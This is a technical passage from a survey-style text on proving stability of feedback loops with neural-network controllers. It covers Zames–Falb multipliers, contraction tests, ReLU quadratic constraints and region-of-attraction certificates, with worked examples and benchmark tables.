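Integral terms need more care. Over one step the integral changes by the area under the graph between v and $v^+$, and the sector does not bound this area well, because the function may jump about between the two points. Slopes in [0, 1] do give a bound:

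$$\int_v^{v^+}\varphi(s)\,ds \;\le\; w^+(v^+ - v) - \tfrac12(w^+ - w)^2.$$

The right side contains $w^+$, the output at the next step, so the LMI has to include it as another signal. *Stability Analysis of Discrete-time Lure Systems with Slope-restricted Odd Monotonic Nonlinearities* (2015) extends this approach with a function V that also depends quadratically on the activation outputs. V reduces to the Lur'e–Postnikov function when the additional terms are zero.

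### Comparing signals at different times

Another way to use the fact that the activation function does not change over time is to compare its inputs and outputs at different times. This leads to the multipliers of O'Shea, Zames and Falb, which most papers call Zames–Falb multipliers.

Let φ have slopes in [0, 1] and φ(0) = 0. Then the output w = φ(v) never decreases as v increases, and neither does the remainder r = v − φ(v). So w and r are large at the same times. A sum of products is largest when large values meet large values, which gives, for any shift j,

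$$\sum_t w_tr_t \;\ge\; \sum_t w_tr_{t-j},$$

where signals before the starting time count as zero. The case j = 1 is the off-by-one constraint,

$$\sum_{t=0}^{k} w_t(r_t - r_{t-1}) \ge 0 \quad\text{for every } k.$$

*Analysis and Design of Optimization Algorithms via Integral Quadratic Constraints* (2014) derives it for the gradients of convex functions, with an optimization algorithm in place of the plant. The proof is short for a scalar activation. Let $q_t$ be the area under the graph of w against r, from 0 to the current point. As r moves from $r_{t-1}$ to $r_t$, the final height $w_t$ times the width is at least the area covered, because w never decreases with r, so $w_t(r_t - r_{t-1}) \ge q_t - q_{t-1}$. Summed over t, the right side telescopes to $q_k$, which is non-negative, so the sum of the left side is non-negative too.

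Individual terms can be negative. If the input of a tanh neuron goes from 0 to 2 and then back to 1, the two terms are 0.999 and −0.607. Only the running total is guaranteed to be nonnegative, so a sector-type argument for a single step does not work. The stored area $q_t$ equals $\int_0^{v_t}\varphi(s)\,ds - w_t^2/2$, so the constraint brings the Lur'e–Postnikov integral into the LMI without writing it into V. The constraint uses the values of v and w but no derivative of v, so it applies to neurons in every layer.

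The general causal multiplier averages over several shifts with weights $h_j \ge 0$ that add up to at most 1:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{k} w_t\Bigl(r_t - \sum_{j\ge1}h_jr_{t-j}\Bigr) \ge 0.$$

In *Discrete-Time Stability Analysis of ReLU Feedback Systems via Integral Quadratic Constraints* (2025), Vahedi Noori, Hu and colleagues also include shifts in the other direction, which pair the current remainder with past outputs. The frequency condition for one neuron becomes

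$$\mathrm{Re}\,\bigl[M(z)(G(z) - 1)\bigr] < 0 \quad\text{for } |z| = 1, \qquad M(z) = 1 - \sum_j h_jz^{-j}.$$

The circle criterion is the case M = 1. In continuous time, an average over the past with exponentially decaying weights replaces the shifts, and the Popov factor 1 + jωq is a limit of the resulting multipliers.

For the sampled two-neuron loop, the off-by-one multiplier $M(z) = 1 - az^{-1}$ does what the Popov factor did before. It cancels the denominator of $G(z) = (1-a)W/(z-a)$, and at $z = e^{i\theta}$ the condition reduces to

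$$(1-a)\,|w|\,|\sin\theta| < 1 - a\cos\theta.$$

The tightest angle has cos θ = a, and there the inequality becomes w² < (1 + a)/(1 − a). This is exactly the limit at which the equilibrium loses local stability, so for this loop nothing remains to gain. The results for w > 0 are:

| Test | Fact about the activation | Continuous time | Sampled every 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small gain | output no larger than input | w < 1 | w < 1 |
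| Quadratic V, sector multipliers | sector [0, 1] at each moment | w < 2 | w < 1.90 |
| Integral terms (continuous), off-by-one (sampled) | same function at all times | every w | w < 4.47 |
| Actual limit for tanh | | none | w < 4.47 |

Dynamic multipliers require additional states because the LMI has to refer to past signals. A filter stores these signals, and the unknown matrix P grows to cover the states of both the plant and the filter. In the setup of Vahedi Noori and colleagues, the filter stores N past inputs and N past outputs per neuron for a window of N steps. The off-by-one constraint alone needs one stored number per neuron, the last remainder. For a plant with four states and a controller with 64 neurons, the off-by-one test has 68 states, and P has 2,346 unknown entries. Shifts of up to five steps in both directions for every neuron raise this to 644 states and 207,690 entries.

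The stability proof also changes, because the quadratic function of the extended state may rise in a single step and so is not strictly a Lyapunov function. The proof instead sums the LMI's inequality over all steps and drops the non-negative running total. This bounds the sum of |x|² over all time, which forces x to zero. The argument needs P to be positive semidefinite, and Vahedi Noori and colleagues note that it automatically is when the multiplier uses shifts in one direction only.

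### A stable loop that Zames–Falb multipliers miss

Earlier tests for slope-restricted activations turned out to be special cases of the Zames–Falb test, and nobody had found a stronger one. Joaquin Carrasco therefore conjectured that the test is also necessary, so that a loop with no suitable multiplier is unstable for some function in the class. Kharitenko (2026), in *Existence of stable Lur'e systems for which the O'Shea-Zames-Falb stability test fails*, disproved this with the single-neuron loop

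$$G(z) = \frac{1.1z + 0.6}{z^2 + 1.8z + 0.9}.$$

Zames–Falb multipliers certify stability for slopes up to about 1.841. A known criterion shows that some function makes the system unstable once the slope limit reaches 2.1471. Kharitenko's test certifies stability for slopes up to 2.1466, which closes almost the whole gap between those two values.

Zames–Falb multipliers combine products of an input and an output. Kharitenko also allows products of two inputs or two outputs, and includes every quadratic inequality that holds for all similarly ordered sequences in a window of N samples. The work started from a two-sample inequality of this kind, from ChatGPT 5.5, that no Zames–Falb multiplier reproduces. To rule out rounding errors in the solver, the paper includes a certificate in exact fractions for slope 2, already well above 1.841.

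The new test has to treat each ordering of the samples separately. There are (N + 1)! orderings, or 720 for the window of five that reaches 2.1466, which is manageable for one neuron but impractical for long windows. In practice, Zames–Falb multipliers remain the strongest general-purpose option, but their failure to certify a loop no longer suggests that the loop is unstable for some function in the class.

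### Contraction: comparing two trajectories

Unlike all these tests, a contraction test does not require a known equilibrium. If all trajectories approach one another exponentially in some fixed norm, the loop has exactly one equilibrium for each constant input, and every trajectory converges to it.

For activations with slopes in [0, 1], the differences between two trajectories satisfy $\Delta w_i(\Delta v_i - \Delta w_i) \ge 0$, the sector inequality with differences in place of signals. The quadratic test carries over with one additional term for the rate c:

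$$\begin{pmatrix} A^\top P + PA + 2cP & PB + C^\top Q \\ \cdot & -2Q \end{pmatrix} \preceq 0,$$

with Q positive and diagonal. Any loop that passes the quadratic test strictly is therefore also contracting, provided its activations satisfy the slope bound and not merely the sector. One computation covers every bias. The two-neuron loop contracts at rate c = 1 − |w|/2 for |w| < 2.

As with synchronization, the integral terms do not carry over to contraction, and the loss is real. *Contracting Neural Networks* uses the weights of the two-neuron loop with w = 4 to show that diagonal stability of W − I does not imply contraction. The switching example above leads to the same conclusion. The difference between two nearby trajectories obeys the linearized loop, whose slopes change along the trajectories. A strong input that drives the neurons in and out of saturation with the right timing would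 push neighbouring trajectories apart, although all trajectories converge to one point under any constant input.

Two papers from April 2026 derive the LMI for firing-rate and Hopfield networks, in continuous and discrete time. *Contracting Neural Networks* shows that assuming monotone activations, with slopes in [0, 1] instead of [−1, 1], enlarges the set of weights that pass. Weights that pass a discrete-time test also pass the continuous-time one, and W passes for a firing-rate network exactly when its transpose passes for a Hopfield network.

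The papers describe these conditions as sharp. In *A Nonlinear Separation Principle via Contraction Theory*, Gokhale, Proskurnikov and colleagues (2026) use the term to mean that no stronger condition follows from the S-procedure with quadratic inequalities on differences. A complete check of contraction for every activation in the class, in a given quadratic norm, requires one matrix inequality for each combination of slopes 0 and 1. That is 2ⁿ inequalities for n neurons, or about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ for 64 neurons, while the sharp condition requires only one LMI. The LMI may fail where the complete check succeeds, but for the two-neuron loop both tests have the same limit, |w| = 2.

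For symmetric W, the result is exact in a stronger sense. When the largest eigenvalue α of W is between 0 and 1, the LMI certifies the rate 1 − α. The linear network with φ(s) = s converges at exactly this rate, so no test could certify a faster one. When α ≥ 1, W must fail the test because that linear network does not converge.

Gokhale and colleagues also use contraction to join a controller to an observer. If the controller makes the plant contracting when it has access to the true state, and the observer is contracting by itself, the combined loop is globally exponentially stable. The combined loop need not be contracting, and an engineer can design the two parts separately.

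### Loops with only positive weights

When every connection is excitatory, the limit of contraction is also the limit of uniqueness. Avram (2026), in *Threshold Networks*, studies

$$x' = -Vx + B\Phi(\beta Wx),$$

on non-negative states, where V is a matrix such that −V is stable and Metzler, and B and W have no negative entries. All neurons share one non-negative response Φ with slopes between 0 and L. Write ρ for the largest absolute value of an eigenvalue. If $\beta\rho(BWV^{-1}) < 1/L$, every such response gives a single equilibrium that attracts all trajectories exponentially. Avram takes this half from earlier work by Davydov and colleagues.

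The other half is new. If $\beta\rho(BWV^{-1}) > 1/L$, then for any m, some response in the class gives the network at least m locally stable equilibria. In the scalar loop $x' = -x + \Phi(\beta x)$, for example, the equilibria are the points where the graph of Φ meets the line through the origin with slope 1/β. If 1/β is below L, the graph can follow this line like a staircase, with rises no steeper than L, and cross it on each of m flat treads. Each of these crossings is a stable equilibrium because the slope of Φ there is zero.

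The threshold is exact for the class of responses but may not be exact for a particular one, because the staircase depends on m. Avram leaves the case of equality open. The theorem does not cover negative weights, which can make a large difference in the two-neuron loop. If both weights are w > 0, the neurons excite each other and the small-gain threshold is w = 1. This threshold is exact for tanh, because the loop has a second equilibrium in the positive quadrant as soon as w exceeds 1. If the sign of one weight is reversed, the small-gain threshold is still w = 1, but the loop is globally stable for every w.

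## Sharper tests for ReLU networks

A test for slope-restricted activations has to cover the zero function, so it rejects any controller for a plant that is unstable without control. If every activation in the network is ReLU, the test only has to cover ReLU.

### Products of inequalities

A number w equals ReLU(v) exactly when

$$w \ge 0, \qquad w \ge v, \qquad w(w - v) = 0.$$

The equation allows only w = 0 or w = v, and the inequalities determine which. *Stability Analysis of Feedback Systems with ReLU Nonlinearities via Semialgebraic Set Representation* (Nishinaka, Saeki and colleagues, 2024) builds its tests on this description.

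The equation is quadratic, so it can enter an LMI directly. The two inequalities are linear, but multiplying them together gives quadratic ones. For any two neurons i and j,

$$w_iw_j \ge 0, \qquad (w_i - v_i)(w_j - v_j) \ge 0, \qquad w_i(w_j - v_j) \ge 0.$$

None of these follows from a sector or slope condition. The function f(s) = s/2 has slope 1/2 everywhere, which lies in [0, 1], but inputs 1 and −1 make the first two products −1/4, and inputs 1 and 1 make the third −1/4. Conversely, ReLU's slope inequality for a pair of neurons is the sum of two products of the third type, so the products imply the slope condition.

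Vahedi Noori, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Stability and Performance Analysis of Discrete-Time ReLU Recurrent Neural Networks*, collect all of them in one expression:

$$(w-v)^\top Q\,(w-v) + w^\top R\,w + 2\,w^\top S\,(w-v) \ge 0.$$

Q and R are symmetric with non-negative entries, and S has non-negative entries off its diagonal. The diagonal entries of S can have any sign because they multiply the terms $w_i(w_i - v_i)$, which are zero. These matrices improve the test only for networks with at least two neurons, because a single neuron's products with itself are squares or zero.

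### A pair of neurons on an unstable plant

Take again the plant $x' = x + u$ with the controller $u = -2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x) + 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$, which the sector test rejected. Write $w_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ and $w_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$. The equations for the two neurons are $w_1^2 = w_1x$ and $w_2^2 = -w_2x$. Expanding a square and substituting them gives

$$(w_1 - w_2 - x)^2 = -\bigl[\,w_1w_2 + (w_1 - x)(w_2 + x)\,\bigr].$$

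The left side cannot be negative. The right side cannot be positive, because both terms in the bracket are products of non-negative numbers. So both sides are zero and $w_1 - w_2 = x$. With V = x²,

$$V' = 2x(x - 2w_1 + 2w_2) = -2x^2,$$

and the loop is globally asymptotically stable.

A solver reaches the same conclusion by finding multipliers. The value 4 for each of the two products and 5 for each sector inequality will do:

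$$V' + 4w_1w_2 + 4(w_1 - x)(w_2 + x) + 5w_1(x - w_1) + 5w_2(-x - w_2)$$
$$= -2x^2 + 5x(w_1 - w_2) - 4(w_1 - w_2)^2 - w_1^2 - w_2^2.$$

The first three terms on the right form a negative definite expression in x and $w_1 - w_2$, because 5² is less than 4 · 2 · 4, so the whole expression is negative definite.

The product $(w_1 - x)(w_2 + x)$ contains −x², which with the weight 4 turns the plant's +2x² into −2x², so the matrix A no longer has to be stable by itself. This works only because the two neurons receive inputs of opposite sign, so one of them is always on. With a single ReLU, the state of this plant would grow without bound on the side where the neuron is off.

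### Local stability is global stability

ReLU satisfies ReLU(αv) = α ReLU(v) for every α ≥ 0. Suppose x(t) is a trajectory of a loop that consists of a linear system and ReLU neurons without biases. Then αx(t) is also a trajectory, because both sides of the differential equation scale by α.

Nishinaka and colleagues use this to prove that the origin of such a loop is globally asymptotically stable if and only if it is locally asymptotically stable. Suppose every trajectory that starts within distance δ of the origin converges. Any other starting state can be multiplied by a small positive α that brings it within δ. The trajectory from the scaled state converges, and the original trajectory is 1/α times as large, so it converges too. Their theorem allows feedthrough if the norm of D is below 1, which makes the loop well-posed.

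A loop of this kind therefore has no region of attraction to estimate. However, its local stability is harder to establish than usual. The origin lies on the kink of every neuron, so the loop has no linear approximation there whose eigenvalues would determine stability.

Biases destroy the scaling property. The controller

$$u = -2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x + 1) + 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x - 1) + 2$$

equals −2x for x between −1 and 1 and is constant outside that interval. On the plant $x' = x + u$ it stabilizes the origin locally, but states beyond ±2 diverge.

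Biases also rule out some of the products. After the shift to a nonzero equilibrium, a product stays purely quadratic in the deviations only if both of its factors are zero at the equilibrium. The factors that are zero there are $w_i - v_i$ for neurons that are on and $w_i$ for neurons that are off. In the three-neuron controller from the opening section, neurons 1 and 3 are on and neuron 2 is off, so the products of $w_1 - v_1$, $w_2$ and $w_3 - v_3$ remain usable. The product $w_1w_3$ equals 6 at the equilibrium, so it is unusable.

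### Proving instability

With the activation known exactly, a failed test can sometimes yield a proof of instability. When an LMI has no solution, a companion problem, the dual LMI, always has one. For the ReLU test, the dual solution is a nonzero positive semidefinite matrix H with one row for each state and each neuron. Nishinaka and colleagues prove that if H has rank one, it contains a state $x_0$ and neuron outputs $w_0 = \mathrm{ReLU}(Cx_0 + Dw_0)$ with

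$$Ax_0 + Bw_0 = \lambda x_0, \qquad \lambda \ge 0.$$

By the scaling property, the trajectory from $x_0$ is $e^{\lambda t}x_0$, which never reaches the origin. In one example with two states and five neurons, λ is 0.1037. The state doubles about every 6.7 time units along this ray, where only one neuron is active. A trajectory from (1, 1) in the same loop converges, so a few simulations could easily have missed the instability.

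If H has a higher rank, the result is inconclusive, and Nishinaka and colleagues then use a hierarchy of larger LMIs. The N-th LMI stacks N copies of the state and outputs, multiplied by successive powers of λ, and adds the equations that link them. In another example with two states and five neurons, the first two levels were inconclusive and the third proved instability. The matrix at level three has 21 rows, compared with 165 in the standard hierarchy for polynomial problems. It is an open question whether a high enough level always finds such a ray if one exists. The method can only find instability that occurs along a ray, so it misses loops that have no such ray but whose trajectories spiral outward.

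### Lifting and the 2024 benchmark

A loop with one neuron has no second neuron's output to multiply by, but the neuron's output at one time step can be multiplied by its output at another. In discrete time, lifting makes these products available by treating N consecutive steps as one long step from $x_k$ to $x_{k+N}$. The neuron's outputs at those N steps become the outputs of N separate neurons, so the number of neurons grows by a factor of N while the state dimension stays the same. V must decrease over each block of N steps but may rise within it.

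Vahedi Noori and colleagues tried this in 2024 on a standard test problem, with the plant

$$G(z) = \frac{2z + 0.92}{z^2 - 0.5z}$$

in negative feedback with one neuron and a gain α ≥ 0. They looked for the stability margin, meaning the largest α for which a test proves stability. The circle criterion and the Tsypkin criterion, a discrete-time relative of Popov's, both reach 0.651. Zames–Falb multipliers reach 1.087. No test for slopes in [0, 1] can go further, since the neuron φ(v) = v makes the loop unstable at that gain.

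ReLU products gave 0.65 for N = 1 and N = 2, 4.30 for N = 5, 33.5 for N = 8 and 181.5 for N = 12. The search stopped at 200. Slope constraints with the same lifting reached only 0.89. Each search took about five seconds. As a check, the team simulated the ReLU loop at α = 100 from 20 random starting states, and all runs converged.

This loop is stable for every α, which can be shown by hand. The plant's response to a unit pulse is 2, 1.92, 0.96, 0.48 and so on, which is always positive. A ReLU output is never negative and the feedback has a minus sign, so the feedback can only lower the neuron's input. Without feedback, that input would halve at every step after the first. The neuron's output therefore stays below a sequence that decays to zero, and a stable plant with a decaying input settles. Since the loop has no stability limit, every finite margin in the benchmark reflects a limitation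 of the test. The problem shows how much ReLU products can help, but it is unusually favourable because a strong signal switches the neuron off.

### Products with stored signals

Lifting is a crude way to use the past, because V depends only on the state at the block boundaries. In November 2025, Vahedi Noori and colleagues published a test that stores the last N inputs and outputs in a filter, as in the Zames–Falb setup, and lets V depend on them. At every step, the test uses products of the current input and output with the stored ones.

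With $r = v - w$, the off-by-one term $w_t(r_t - r_{t-1})$ is non-negative at every step for ReLU, though it can be negative at a single step for tanh. For ReLU, $w_tr_t = 0$, so the term becomes $w_t(w_{t-1} - v_{t-1})$, a product of two non-negative numbers. The paper proves in general that the Zames–Falb constraints are a special case of the ReLU products.

On the same benchmark, with the search limit raised to 400, the margins were:

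| Constraints | N = 1 | N = 2 | N = 3 | N = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU products, filter | 0.650 | 1.455 | 169.7 | 221.2 |
| ReLU products, lifting | 0.652 | 0.652 | 1.173 | 2.216 |
| Slopes in [0, 1], filter | 0.650 | 0.909 | 0.911 | 0.911 |
| Slopes in [0, 1], lifting | 0.652 | 0.652 | 0.807 | 0.848 |

A filter of length three does nearly as well as lifting with twelve steps. The loop is stable for every α, so the difference between 169.7 and 221.2 means little and may partly come from the solver's limited numerical accuracy at such gains.

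In *Integral Quadratic Constraints for Repeated ReLU*, Vahedi Noori, Hu and colleagues (2026) extend the November test from a single neuron to any number of neurons, with products across both neurons and time. In a two-neuron example, they bound the gain from a disturbance to an output, each measured by the square root of its summed squares. With N = 3, the filter test gives an upper bound of 1.136, compared with 2.357 for lifted ReLU products and 1.698 for the filter test with slope constraints.

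The upper bound of 1.136 is close to the true gain, which is at least 1 because a single pulse on the first disturbance channel passes straight through the first neuron to the output and then turns both neurons off. The paper also proves that a longer filter can never worsen the bound, because the shorter filter's solution, padded with zeros, still satisfies the larger LMI.

### Every quadratic constraint at once

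Products of pairs are convenient, but they don't give every quadratic inequality that holds for ReLU. A network with n neurons has 2ⁿ on/off patterns. Within one pattern, each output is either $v_i$ or 0, and the sign of each input is fixed. So a quadratic inequality in v and w holds for ReLU exactly when, for each pattern, a certain n × n matrix M is copositive, meaning that $z^\top Mz \ge 0$ for all vectors z with non-negative entries.

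*A Complete Set of Quadratic Constraints for Repeated ReLU and Generalizations* (Vahedi Noori, Hu and colleagues, 2024) proves this characterization. It also shows that only ReLU and its mirror image, −ReLU(−v), satisfy all the constraints. Replacing ReLU with its mirror image doesn't change the stability of a loop without biases, because the trajectories only change sign.

The two-neuron loop with ReLU in place of tanh has only four patterns. At w = 2.5 the sector test with a quadratic V fails, since its limit is 2. Now take $V = 2x_1^2 + x_2^2$. If $x_1$ is positive, then whatever the sign of $x_2$,

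$$V' = -4x_1^2 - 2x_2^2 + 5|x_1x_2|,$$

which is negative because 5² is less than 4 · 4 · 2. If $x_1$ is negative and $x_2$ positive, $V' = -4x_1^2 - 2x_2^2 + 10x_1x_2$, and the last term is negative. If both are negative, both neurons are off and V falls. The complete set reproduces this argument.

It extends the provable range from 2 to 2√2 ≈ 2.83. Beyond that, no quadratic V decreases in all four quadrants, even when the activation is known exactly. The Lur'e–Postnikov function, which includes integral terms, proves stability for every w, for ReLU as well.

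In the paper's four-neuron example, the products alone prove stability up to a gain of 0.699, and the complete set proves it up to about 1.10. The computing times were similar, at 17.5 and 22.1 seconds respectively for twenty points on a curve.

A version for differences between two trajectories bounds how strongly a small feedforward network can amplify a change in its input. The standard slope constraints gave a bound of 1.2528, and the complete set gave 1.1817. The largest amplification in ten million random pairs of inputs was also 1.1817, so the second bound is essentially exact.

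Checking whether a matrix is copositive is co-NP-complete, so an efficient general method is unlikely to exist. The usual substitute requires the matrix to be the sum of a positive semidefinite matrix and one with non-negative entries. This condition is exact for up to four neurons and stricter than necessary for more. The computation also grows because the number of patterns doubles with each added neuron.

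### Where the solver gives out

Even the pairwise products grow quickly. A sector test has one multiplier per neuron, while the products need 2n² + n multipliers for n neurons. Lifting replaces n by nN. With a filter, the multipliers grow only in proportion to N, but the size of P grows with n²N². For a plant with four states and a controller with 64 ReLU neurons, the counts are:

| Test | Unknowns |
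|---|---|
| Quadratic V, sector multipliers | 74 |
| ReLU products at one time step | 8,266 |
| ReLU products, lifted over 5 steps | 205,130 |
| ReLU products, filter of length 5 | about 278,000 |
| Complete set | more than 10¹⁹ matrix conditions |

The published ReLU examples have between one and five neurons, so their short computing times say little about controllers of practical size.

Wang, Seiler and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems*, ran a sector-type test as a full LMI with one multiplier per neuron on a laptop with 16 GB of memory. With 50 neurons per layer, the solver handled 60 layers, or 3,000 neurons, and ran out of memory at 80 layers. A test that used products for every pair among 3,000 neurons would need about 18 million multipliers.

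Wang and colleagues also derive a reduced LMI whose size depends only on the widths of the last two layers, and apply it to networks of 5,000 layers. But this LMI relies on slopes in [0, 1], so the plant must again be stable without the network.

A compromise is to keep only some of the products and fix the other multipliers at zero. The test remains valid, and the paired controller needed only two products. When the plant is unstable, products of neurons whose inputs always have opposite signs are good candidates to keep, because they supply the negative term in x² that the sector inequalities lack.

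## Certifying a controller that has already been trained

A controller trained by reinforcement learning usually has bounded output, because either the network or the motor saturates, and the plant is often unstable without control. When both are true, global stability is impossible, and a test that assumes only the sector [0, 1] fails for any weights because that sector includes the zero function, which provides no feedback. It may still be possible to prove that every trajectory starting in some neighbourhood of the equilibrium converges. On a bounded range of inputs, the sector of tanh has a positive lower bound, so the LMI can account for the network's feedback.

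### From a box to an ellipsoid

Yin and colleagues turned this idea into a procedure in 2020 (the journal version followed in 2021), and most of the methods below either build on it or use it as a baseline. It starts with a guess. The analyst picks a number δ and assumes that every input to the first layer stays within δ of its equilibrium value. That gives an interval for each first-layer output. If output j lies within $r_j$ of the middle of its interval, then input i of the second layer lies within

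$$\sum_j |W^2_{ij}|\,r_j$$

of the value that the middles produce. Repeating the step layer by layer gives an interval for the input of every neuron, a technique known as interval bound propagation.

Each interval then gives a sector. A tanh neuron that rests at zero and whose input stays within $\bar v$ of zero lies in the sector $[\tanh(\bar v)/\bar v,\ 1]$. If it rests at $v_*$ and its input ranges from $\underline v$ to $\bar v$, the lower edge is the smaller of

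$$\frac{\tanh\bar v - \tanh v_*}{\bar v - v_*} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{\tanh v_* - \tanh\underline v}{v_* - \underline v},$$

the slopes of the chords from the resting point to the two ends of the interval.

With a sector $[\alpha_i, \beta_i]$ for every neuron and all signals measured from equilibrium, the solver looks for $V = x^\top Px$ and multipliers $\lambda_i \ge 0$ such that

$$V(x^+) - V(x) + \sum_i\lambda_i(w_i - \alpha_iv_i)(\beta_iv_i - w_i) < 0$$

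for all x and w that are not both zero, where v is a linear function of x and w. So far everything depends on the guess about the first layer. A second condition, one for each row $W_i$ of the first weight matrix, makes the guess true:

$$W_iP^{-1}W_i^\top \le \delta^2.$$

The left side is the square of the largest value that $W_ix$ reaches on the ellipsoid $x^\top Px \le 1$. So if the state is in the ellipsoid, the first-layer inputs are within δ and all the sector bounds hold. V then falls over the next step, which keeps the next state in the ellipsoid too. The trajectory therefore never leaves, and V falls to zero. Both conditions are LMIs once the second is rewritten as a slightly larger matrix. The solver picks the solution with the smallest trace of P, which favours a large ellipsoid.

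For the unstable loop $x' = x - 2\tanh(x)$ from the opening section, the continuous-time version of this procedure can certify an interval arbitrarily close to the true region of attraction. On |x| ≤ δ, |tanh(x)| lies between α|x| and |x|, with α = tanh(δ)/δ, so $xx' \le (1 - 2\alpha)x^2$. For x ≠ 0, this bound is negative when α > 1/2, which holds for every δ below 1.915.

The result is weaker for the two-neuron loop. We can write tanh(s) = αs + g(s), where g lies in the sector [0, 1 − α] for |s| ≤ δ. The linear part becomes −I + αW. Since W is skew-symmetric, αW contributes nothing to the derivative of the squared distance, and the circle criterion proves stability for |w| < 2/(1 − α). At w = 10 this requires α > 0.8, which tanh satisfies up to δ ≈ 0.888. The certified region is a disc of radius 0.888, although every trajectory in the plane converges. At w = 100 the radius is only about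 0.25. For this loop, the integral terms of the Lur'e–Postnikov function can prove global stability, but tightening the sector cannot.

Increasing δ enlarges the box, which leaves room for a larger ellipsoid but loosens the sectors. If δ is too large, the LMI has no solution. Yin and colleagues suggest trying a grid of values and keeping the best.

Interval propagation adds looseness because it treats the neurons of a layer as independent. If two first-layer neurons both compute tanh(x) and a second-layer neuron takes their difference, its input is always zero, but the computed interval for |x| ≤ 0.6 is ±1.07. Wide layers make this worse. If δ = 0.1 and a second-layer neuron takes input from 32 neurons with weights of size 0.5, its interval is about ±1.6 and the lower edge of its sector is 0.58, compared with 0.997 in the first layer.

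### A pendulum and a car

Yin and colleagues first tested an inverted pendulum, a mass of 0.15 kg on a rod of 0.5 m with a motor limited to 0.7 N·m. Gravity exerts a torque of up to 0.736 N·m when the rod is horizontal, so the motor cannot hold the rod still beyond about 72 degrees from upright. The controller had two hidden layers of 32 tanh neurons and acted every 0.02 seconds. They trained it by policy gradient, a form of reinforcement learning that adds random variation to the control commands and shifts the weights towards commands that earned more reward. After training, they removed the randomness and used the network's output as the command. They held the biases at zero during training so that the upright position would be an equilibrium.

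The plant is nonlinear because gravity enters through sin θ. They wrote sin θ = θ − q and treated q = θ − sin θ as one more uncertain function in the loop. For angles within 0.73 radians (about 42 degrees), q lies in the sector [0, 0.087] and its slope lies between 0 and 0.2548. They treated the motor limit the same way, using a sector whose lower edge is 0.7 divided by the largest command the network can issue inside the box. With δ = 0.1 the LMI had a solution, and the resulting ellipsoid satisfied the assumptions on the first layer and on the angle. The first layer is almost linear at this δ, so most of the looseness must enter after it.

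The second test was a car keeping its lane at 28 m/s. The four states are the distance to the lane edge, the heading error and their rates of change. The network again had two layers of 32 tanh neurons, and the steering angle saturated at 30 degrees. To allow for an imperfectly known actuator, Yin and colleagues added a stable linear system that takes the steering command and feeds back a signal whose ℓ2 norm is at most a tenth of the command's. The certificate has to hold for every such system. Training had included road curvatures of up to 1/200 per metre, but the analysis set the curvature to zero, so the certificate is for a straight road.

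This example also measured what slope information is worth. With δ = 0.6 they solved the problem once with local sectors only, and once with the off-by-one constraint added for every neuron:

| | Sectors only | Sectors and off-by-one |
|---|---|---|
| Trace of P (smaller is better) | 4.4 | 2.9 |
| Determinant of P⁻¹ | 3.2 × 10⁵ | 1.1 × 10⁶ |
| Largest δ with a solution | 0.67 | 1.4 |

The volume of an ellipsoid is proportional to the square root of this determinant, so a 3.4-fold increase in the determinant means that the certified region grew by a factor of about 1.85. The last row is perhaps more informative. The first-layer sectors are [0.87, 1] at δ = 0.67 and [0.63, 1] at δ = 1.4, so the slope constraint let the solver work with much weaker information about each neuron. This required 64 additional states in the matrix P.

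### One sector for the whole network

A cheaper approach ignores the individual neurons and encloses the whole network π between two linear maps,

$$\Sigma_1y \le \pi(y) \le \Sigma_2y \quad\text{for } y \ge 0,$$

where the inequalities hold entry by entry. Such an enclosure is most useful for positive systems, whose states stay non-negative if they start that way, as concentrations and population sizes do. Montazeri Hedesh and Siami (2024), in *Ensuring Both Positivity and Stability Using Sector-Bounded Nonlinearity*, apply a theorem of Drummond, Guiver and Turner to such loops. Let $x' = Ax + B\pi(Cx)$, where B and C have no negative entries. If $A + B\Sigma_1C$ is Metzler and $A + B\Sigma_2C$ is Hurwitz (all its eigenvalues have negative real parts), every trajectory from a non-negative state converges exponentially to zero. In other words, the Aizerman conjecture holds for positive systems.

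The proof shows what each end of the sector is for. Suppose that some state $x_j$ reaches zero while the others are non-negative. The lower end gives

$$x_j' \ge \sum_{k\neq j}(A + B\Sigma_1C)_{jk}\,x_k \ge 0,$$

because the matrix is Metzler, so $x_j$ cannot become negative. For non-negative states the upper end then gives $x' \le Mx$ with $M = A + B\Sigma_2C$, which is also Metzler. A Metzler matrix that is Hurwitz always has a vector v of positive entries for which every entry of $v^\top M$ is negative, and so $V = v^\top x$ decays exponentially. This V is the weighted sum of absolute values from the linear programs in the Persidskii section, restricted to states where the absolute values do nothing.

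To compute the sector, Montazeri Hedesh and Siami multiply the absolute values of the weights. For a network with q hidden layers, no biases, and activations that satisfy |φ(s)| ≤ c|s|, they prove that the output lies between −Γy and Γy, where

$$\Gamma = c^{\,q}\,|W^{q+1}|\,|W^{q}|\cdots|W^1|$$

and |W| is the matrix of absolute values. For tanh and ReLU, c is 1. The proof passes through the network one layer at a time, since |Wz| is at most |W||z| and the activation multiplies this by at most c.

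The example plant has A with rows (−5, 1) and (3, −5), B = (0.5, 1) and C = I. A tanh network with layers of 10, 15, 15 and 1 neurons imitates a linear-quadratic regulator, the linear controller that minimizes a quadratic cost. The bound is Γ = (2.75, 1.47). The loop passes because the off-diagonal entries of the lower matrix are positive (0.27 and 0.25) and the eigenvalues of the upper matrix are negative (about −6.74 and −0.42). The matrices printed in the paper are for a narrower sector, ±(0.83, 1.18), and the loop also passes with that sector. The computation took 26 microseconds. For a similar network with one layer fewer, the new test took 25 microseconds and the LMI of Yin and colleagues took 0.68 seconds.

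The products of absolute values discard all cancellation between weights, and the resulting error grows with depth. Consider a layer with weight rows (1, 1) and (1, −1). Four such layers with the activation φ(s) = s multiply every input by 4, but the product of absolute values has norm 16, and each further layer multiplies the ratio between the two by √2. Training can hide this effect. In the example, the network with the additional layer had a bound of 3.12, compared with 3.10 for the shallower one, while the product of the layers' norms, another common bound, rose from 5.83 to 6.45. The method does not guarantee that the bound will stay this stable in other networks.

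The more serious limitation is that the sector is symmetric and so contains the zero function. As with the sector [0, 1], the test can therefore succeed only if the plant is stable without the controller, and it can show only that the network does not destabilize the plant.

However, the certificate also covers states with negative entries. The bound |π(y)| ≤ Γ|y| holds for inputs of any sign and implies $|x|' \le (A + B\Gamma C)|x|$ entry by entry, wherever the derivative exists. The weighted sum $v^\top|x|$ then decays from every starting state, so a loop that passes the test is globally stable.

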